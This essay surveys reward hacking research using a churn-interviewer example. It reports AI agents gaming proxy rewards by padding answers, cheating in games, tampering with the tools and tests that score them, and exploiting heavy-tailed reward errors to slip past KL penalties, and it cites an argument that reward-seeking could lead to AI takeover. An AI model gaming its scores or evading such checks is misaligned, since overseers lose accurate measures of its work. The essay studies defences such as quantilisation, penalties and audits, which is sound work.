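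Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways an answer can mislead. This looks like a case of agents neglecting qualities that the reward omits, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether adding more penalties would stop it. They also ran each training configuration only once.

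How a designer combines the criteria also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, then tested it on physician-written criteria not used in training. An AI judge marked both sets. The model's score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to seek care.

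According to the paper, this happens because the sum rewards easy advice as readily as the decision that matters. To check this without training anything, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra medical item, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The company could run a similar test on its old transcripts. Deleting a 12-word sentence containing the customer's reason from a six-question interview would lower S by only 0.01.

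The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Their full method also rewrote each group as a single description and added a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric score, beating the weighted sum on both, but was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. An answer can still make up for failing one group by meeting another, though it can no longer do so with criteria inside the same group.

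*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria and their sum but scores each training step on a random subset of the criteria. Every answer to a prompt is scored on the same subset, which changes from one step to the next. The incentive stays almost the same on average, but a trick that satisfies a single criterion earns reward less reliably.

When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the full science rubrics, its score from a stronger judge not used in training fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping about half the criteria at each step reduced the fall to 16.4 points. Both versions peaked at nearly the same score, so dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones, but this did worse than the ordinary fixed rubric.

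Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's creative writing to the untrained model's almost every time. They also preferred its answers in general dialogue, but by a smaller margin. In science, one judge strongly preferred the trained model and the other strongly preferred the untrained one. Much of this evidence consists of one AI model judging another, so the disagreement over science is a reason to be cautious about all of it.

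### Failures that survive a correct formula

Even if the company found a formula that captured its purpose perfectly, the interviewer could interfere with the measurement. An agent with access to the tools, logs or tests that produce its score may be able to change them instead of doing the task, so that the score is calculated from inputs the agent has altered. Wang and colleagues place this tampering at the far end of a scale that starts with padding and flattery.

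The agent might also learn a different goal from the one the reward specifies, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still played skilfully, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

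The same could happen to an interviewer rewarded for exactly what the company wants. Suppose nearly every customer during training had left because of technical faults. An interviewer that always asked about faults would have collected plenty of usable reasons. If the company then raised its prices, the interviewer might keep asking about faults while customers left because of the increase.

Goal misgeneralisation needs a different repair from reward hacking, although Wang and colleagues list it among the near-synonyms. Gaming raises the score, but in this case a correct score would fall as soon as the company applied it to the new customers. The company needs more varied training calls, including some with customers who left over price, and it can't get them by changing the formula.

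Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues more broadly in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained on a reward will not necessarily come to want that reward, although people often assume it will. He points out that a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses reward to adjust the agent, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. This process doesn't require the agent to represent the reward, let alone pursue it. An interviewer rewarded for usable reasons might develop a habit of asking follow-up questions, or a tendency to seek out complaints, without caring about the score itself.

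If Turner is right, a designer should ask what behaviour a reward will strengthen, given what the agent is likely to do during training. That matters more than whether the reward would still be safe if an agent maximised it without limit. A crude reward might train a good interviewer if the interviewer never came across the reward's worst exploits.

Training can still move the interviewer from B to G whether or not it wants a high score, so Turner's argument doesn't make proxy gaming less likely during training. The argument counts against the further claim that the finished agent would look for new ways to raise its reward once in use.

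The argument also applies only to an interviewer trained by reinforcement learning. An interviewer that tests lists of questions and keeps the highest-scoring list does optimise S, because the designer programmed it to compare their scores.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, took a different view of capable models in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). A model that understands how people train it could learn to work out what will earn a high reward and then do that. Training would strengthen this strategy because it works on every task, including those where the reward is mistaken. This is consistent with Turner's reasoning, since reward could strengthen reward-seeking too, but Cotra and Turner disagree about how likely it is.

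Cotra's view gets some support from recent evidence, cited by Wang and colleagues, that training on minor shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. But behaviour alone often can't settle the question. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that models which kept a memory of earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started. That would happen whether a model wanted to win by any means or copied whatever had worked before.

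### Can designers patch the problem?

Many engineers treat each case of gaming as a fault whose cause they can find and fix. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy. It proves that, under its assumptions, a policy optimised for the repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as the policy the designer started with. Even Skalse and colleagues, who are not optimistic about proxies, wrote in 2022 that careful designers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

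Wang and Huang take the opposite view and call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They compare repairs to whack-a-mole, because each one tends to send the agent towards some quality that nobody has yet measured. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, a score compresses many features of an answer into one number, so very different answers get the same score, and training pushes the agent towards whichever is easiest to produce. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the problem to adding the rewards together, which can steer training towards easy signals even when every signal is meaningful.

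If gaming is a series of faults, each repair should leave less damage than the last, and new exploits should become rarer or harder to find. If gaming is structural, each repair should improve the quality it targets while some unmeasured quality declines, and the damage should never fully disappear.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' results, a better judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, as an engineer would hope. But a loss remained in both fields, largely in qualities that the rubrics gave little weight, as Wang and Huang would expect. The remaining loss in science is small enough that a somewhat better rubric might turn it into a gain.

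Whether design L counts as a success also depends on what the company expected. If it hoped to get B back, the repair failed. But if L yielded 30 usable reasons per 100 invited, the company would have twice as many as it got with G, and a veto on leading questions might add more. Wang and Huang prove only that some quality will get less effort than it ideally should, so repairs could still steadily improve the system without ever making it perfect.

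The sources disagree more sharply about how an agent's capability affects gaming. Wang and Huang predict that the same model will neglect unmeasured qualities more when it has more tools, but they leave testing this to future work. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, stronger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, which is consistent with that prediction. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that most of the models it tested cheated more as tasks got harder. A given task is easier for a more capable model, so that model might cheat less on it, even if it could cheat more skilfully.

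A fair test would repair the same reward several times, train a fresh agent after each repair, and score each agent on a measure of quality that none of the repairs had used. The gap between the agent and the best achievable result should keep shrinking if the engineers are right, but if Wang and Huang are right, it should level off above zero and widen when the agent gets more tools.

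## Limiting and checking the optimisation

A company without a better score can still control how strongly it optimises its interviewer for the current one. It can stop the search early, keep the interviewer close to behaviour the company already trusts, or revise the goal between rounds. It can also check the results against a measure that it leaves out of the optimisation.

### How far an agent can push a proxy

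The best-known evidence for limiting optimisation comes from Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 saw true reward rise and then fall. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it from about 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised GPT-3 models for higher scores from the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

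A simple formula fitted each method. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the model it started as, the gain in true reward is roughly

- d(α − βd) for keeping the best of n answers
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α is how fast the true reward would rise if nothing went wrong, and β is how fast errors reduce the gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of about 150 answers gives the largest gain, and the gain falls to zero at about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

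Larger judges and more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced its fall after the peak. The size of the language model hardly changed where that peak came. But the experiments cover only the gap between two AI judges, and a real project also has a gap between people's ratings and what they want.

In later studies, the fall comes at different points, and sometimes not at all. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran about 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward, so that percentage depends partly on how many blends stayed close to the original. In *Better Call Reward*, a legal model lost accuracy within the first tenth of its training, with no rise at any of the early checkpoints. A company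 therefore can't assume that a stopping point that was safe for another system will be safe for its own.

### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall with the geometry that Skalse and colleagues used, in which each policy is a point and each reward is an uphill direction. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. An agent that optimises the proxy moves straight uphill until it reaches a face, then moves along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

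Suppose the proxy rises fastest towards the north and the true reward rises fastest towards a direction 50° east of north. While the agent walks north, each metre raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.64. The agent then meets a wall that runs 60° west of north. Sliding along the wall still raises the proxy by 0.5 a metre, but it lowers the true reward by 0.34 a metre, because the agent is now moving at 110° to the direction in which the true reward rises fastest.

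The stopping rule needs one fact about the proxy's error, an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the proxy's steepest possible gain per unit of distance

If the agent moves at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward falls when that angle exceeds 90°, and φ + θ exceeds 90° exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. In the example, the proxy's gain along the wall (cos φ) is 0.5, which is less than sin 50° (0.77), so the agent stops at the wall.

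In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle θ, and the actual one is usually less adverse. In the example, if the wall had run 60° *east* of north, the proxy would still have gained 0.5 a metre and the agent would still have stopped, even though continuing would have raised the true reward by 0.98 a metre.

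The guarantee no longer holds if the designer sets θ too low, and the agent may then do as much damage as one that never stops optimising. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. This requires some access to the purpose, and the estimate is limited by the range of behaviour the experts have seen.

### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Developers of language models more often penalise the model according to how far it moves from its starting behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked much like stopping training early. The true reward at any given distance from the start was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

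*Correlated Proxies* makes a case for a different penalty. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and we measure gains over that policy in standard deviations, the paper proves that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

The χ² divergence compares how often the new policy and the base policy reach each combination of situation and action. It is the new policy's frequency divided by the base policy's, averaged under the new policy, minus 1.

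Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so a gain is no longer guaranteed. If the new policy always does something that the base policy did once in 100 calls, χ² is 99, and the proxy would have to rise by about six standard deviations before the formula guaranteed a gain.

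The usual penalty for language models compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. In a long task, small changes in action can add up and lead the agent to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* demonstrates this with a simulated diabetes patient and a proxy that rewards spending less on insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin each time than the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations reached, called an *occupancy* penalty, would count that difference.

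The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, including among the negative numbers.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
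| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not attempted |

Occupancy penalties achieved more than 80% of the available improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only about a fifth in pandemic policy. An agent that stays near a mediocre policy can't find a very different and much better one. The researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a designer usually can't do. However, the occupancy penalties worked well over a range of strengths.

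The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply and stops, but they differ for an agent that holds a conversation, such as the interviewer. Occupancy penalties are harder to apply because nobody can calculate the divergence directly, so the researchers had to train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

### Why rare, enormous errors get past a penalty

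Kwa and colleagues showed that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, an agent can get a high average reward with almost no KL penalty. The divergence stays small because each output adds only the logarithm of how much more likely it has become, weighted by how often the agent produces it.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². An error above 10,000 then happens once in 100 million outputs, and such errors average 20,000. If the agent raises their frequency to one in 2,000, its average reward goes up by 10, with a KL penalty of about 0.005. If it gains the same 10 points by producing errors above a million more often, the penalty is only about 0.00007. The penalty for the same gain shrinks towards zero as the errors get bigger, and the agent's work need not improve at all. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would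 incur a penalty of at least 50.

Moving the KL penalty from actions to situations doesn't remove this weakness. The χ² divergence works better here because it grows with the ratio itself. In this example, the χ² penalty is about 25 whichever threshold the agent uses. With a still heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5, the χ² penalty would also shrink towards zero.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find these policies. They searched for text that would get an extreme reward from one model, but producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

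### Quantilisation

Another way to restrain an agent is to limit how much more likely it can make any option. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this called *quantilisation*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

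A quantiliser starts with a source of options that the designer considers reasonably safe, such as question lists that experienced interviewers would write. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q at 10%, no option can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the original source. So for any harm, including one that nobody has thought of,

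expected harm ≤ expected harm from the original source ÷ q

Suppose one list in 1,000 leads the interviewer to promise refunds, which costs the company $100,000. A random list then costs $100 on average, while a maximiser might choose the $100,000 list every time. A quantiliser's choice costs at most $1,000 on average, because it can make any list at most 10 times as likely as random selection would. This limit also rules out the trick in the heavy-tailed example, where the agent made huge errors 50,000 times more likely.

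Suppose one in 100 of the interviewer's drafts is vague in the way that design G (two vague prompts) is, and that a vague list always scores highest. An agent that keeps the best of 100 drafts picks a vague list 63% of the time. A quantiliser with q at 10% picks a vague list at most 10% of the time. The drawback is lower ordinary quality, because the company gets a typical list from the top tenth instead of the best one.

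The guarantee limits harm but doesn't ensure any benefit. It also weakens over repeated choices. Ten choices could make a particular sequence of lists up to ten billion times more likely, which matters if the harm comes from the combination of lists. The guarantee also depends on the original source being safe, so a company that lets the interviewer write the drafts after months of training on S has little protection.

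An agent that compares finished lists can quantilise easily, but it is less clear how to build quantilising into a trained policy. Someone replying in the comments on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls that an open problem.

### Revising the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model an agent whose proxy covers only some of the things the designer values. Without further assumptions, seeing the results at regular intervals does not ensure that the designer can replace the proxy before it does much harm. The agent might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first review, so the safest plan is still to switch the agent off at once.

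Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to make room for the attributes in its proxy. At each review, the designer sets the proxy to the attributes where a little more room would add the most value. They prove that total value keeps rising under this procedure if reviews are frequent enough for how fast the agent changes things.

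Suppose the first proxy for their content feed again covers revenue and engagement quality. By the first review, revenue has risen from 1 to 5.5 and engagement quality from 1 to 4.5, while diversity has dropped from 7 to 3 and well-being from 7 to 6.4. Total value has risen from 16 to 19.4, but diversity is now the scarcest attribute, so the designer replaces revenue with diversity in the proxy. The agent then stops reducing diversity.

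The proof also requires that the agent not interfere with the reviews. If the agent can hold every attribute outside its current proxy fixed, a version of the procedure that pairs the most valuable attribute with the least valuable one leads to the best possible state. In practice, knowing what a little more of each attribute is worth is probably the hardest requirement for the designer to meet, since it includes attributes that were too hard to measure.

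For a learned reward, Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the judge k times would raise the final true reward by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. Retraining wouldn't help with ordinary random error in the judge, which lowers α.

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, has the agent do some of the revision. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the designer's purpose rather than as the purpose itself. It starts with a set of possible purposes and uses Bayes' rule to weight each by how likely a designer with that purpose would have been to write this reward for the situations they had in mind.

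Suppose the interviewer considers two possible purposes, a high S for its own sake and a large number of usable reasons. Design B (six good questions) serves both better than A (the original ten), so a designer who had seen only those two might have written S for either purpose, and the interviewer can't tell which from the score. G is better than B for the first purpose but worse for the second, so a cautious interviewer would keep B or ask the company. This caution works only if the interviewer has considered a purpose close to the real one. An interviewer that had never considered usable reasons would adopt G.

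### Held-out measures and audits

All these methods require the designer to know something about the purpose, such as an angle, a correlation or a safe source of options. It is often simpler to measure directly how well a sample of the agent's work serves the purpose.

*Better Call Reward* shows how soon such a check can help. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to maximise a weighted sum of citations (1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3) when asked to answer yes-or-no legal questions and put the answer at the end. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of replies that contained an answer fell from 90% to 10.9%.

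The score rewarded longer replies up to about 308 words, but the software cut every reply off at 256 tokens. The model may have run out of tokens before it reached its answer, or it may have learned not to commit to one. The researchers couldn't tell which, and they tested only one model, one set of weights and one training run.

They checked accuracy on 84 held-out questions three times early in the training, which lasted 476 steps.

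| Training step | Score | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The drop at step 30 is five questions and could easily be chance. By step 45 it is 14 questions, about twice the standard error. A developer watching this measure would have had good reason to stop then, with 90% of the training still to run.

Tracking the correlation between score and true reward would have been less useful, because it stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.02. A correlation that low shows the score was a poor guide, but it did not change noticeably at the collapse. The paper's regret gap did grow, but it relies on the first tenth of training being healthy, and accuracy fell from 50% to 33% in that period.

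The true reward in those calculations also did not reflect much of the damage. It gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average zero. On the 320 questions, this measure would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.035.

A fourth measure failed because it overlapped with the score. The researchers designed it to detect answers that only looked lawyerly, but it used citations, jargon and length, as the score did. In practice it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every reply got close to the maximum, so the measure no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o overlapped with the model's reward in the same way.

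The subscription company could audit its interviewer by having someone read a random sample of transcripts and count how many contain a usable reason. About 64% of finished calls yield a usable reason under B, and 16% under G. Suppose the company reads 20 finished calls and raises an alarm if eight or fewer contain a usable reason. The audit would miss G about once in 500 audits, and would wrongly raise the alarm over B about once in 40.

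Detecting a small decline requires reading far more transcripts. The company would need more than 200 to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 64% to 55%, and two readers may disagree about what counts. The company should also multiply the result by the completion rate, because otherwise an interviewer that drives away all but the most talkative customers would look excellent.

### When a held-out measure starts choosing designs

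Once the company uses audits to pick a design, the audit result becomes another score to optimise. Suppose 50 question lists all yield a usable reason in 64% of calls. If the company reads 20 transcripts for each list and keeps the list with the highest count, the winner will have usable reasons in about 87% of its transcripts on average, purely by luck. This is ordinary overfitting, which Gao and colleagues describe as a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is performance on a limited sample.

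Using the audit only to reject bad designs slows this down but doesn't prevent it. A vague list passes the 20-call audit about once in 500 tries. If the interviewer submits 500 different vague lists and the company adopts the first list that passes, it will more likely than not adopt a vague one.

Reading a new sample of calls after choosing a list removes the effect of luck, but not a mistake that the reader makes every time, such as counting the reasons that design L suggests to customers. The more designs the company selects this way, the more likely it is to find one like L. To detect such a design, the company needs a different measure, such as whether cancellations fall after it fixes the faults that customers named.

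*Correlated Proxies* used a larger and more reliable reward model as the "true" reward in its chatbot experiment. This model was good enough to expose the smaller reward model's failures, but the researchers didn't report a chatbot trained on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

### What would have caught design G

For an interviewer that tests whole question lists, the company has several chances to catch G before most customers hear it.

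| Measure | When it acts | Effect on G |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the list | Before the trial | Probably catches it, because G never asks directly why the customer left |
| Quantilisation | When the agent picks a list | Cuts the chance of a vague list from 63% to 10% or less |
| Penalty on unfamiliar calls | When the agent picks a list | Blocks G if nearly all earlier calls included a direct question |
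| Audit of 20 transcripts | After the trial, before launch | Catches it about 499 times in 500 |
| Correlation of S with usable reasons | After someone has counted G's reasons | Swings from 1 to −0.89 |

The company learns nothing from the correlation in this case. With only A and B to compare, the correlation has to be exactly 1 or −1, and by the time the company can include G, it already knows that G yields 15 usable reasons. The audit takes about an hour of listening, since each of G's calls lasts three minutes.

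The penalty would probably have discouraged some good designs too. If every earlier interviewer had asked ten questions, B's six-question calls would also have looked unfamiliar.

Because G really is worse than B, Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule would reject G if the company had set a correct limit on the angle between S and the purpose. But the company would have had to estimate that angle from A and B, where S and usable reasons rose together, so it could easily have set the limit too low. A cap on the number of drafts would have helped only if the interviewer happened to write B before G.

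There is no single moment at which to catch G in a trained policy. If the share of calls with a usable reason falls steadily from 64% to 16% over ten weeks, and the company audits 20 calls a week, the alarm will more likely than not go off by the fourth week, when the share is about 45%.
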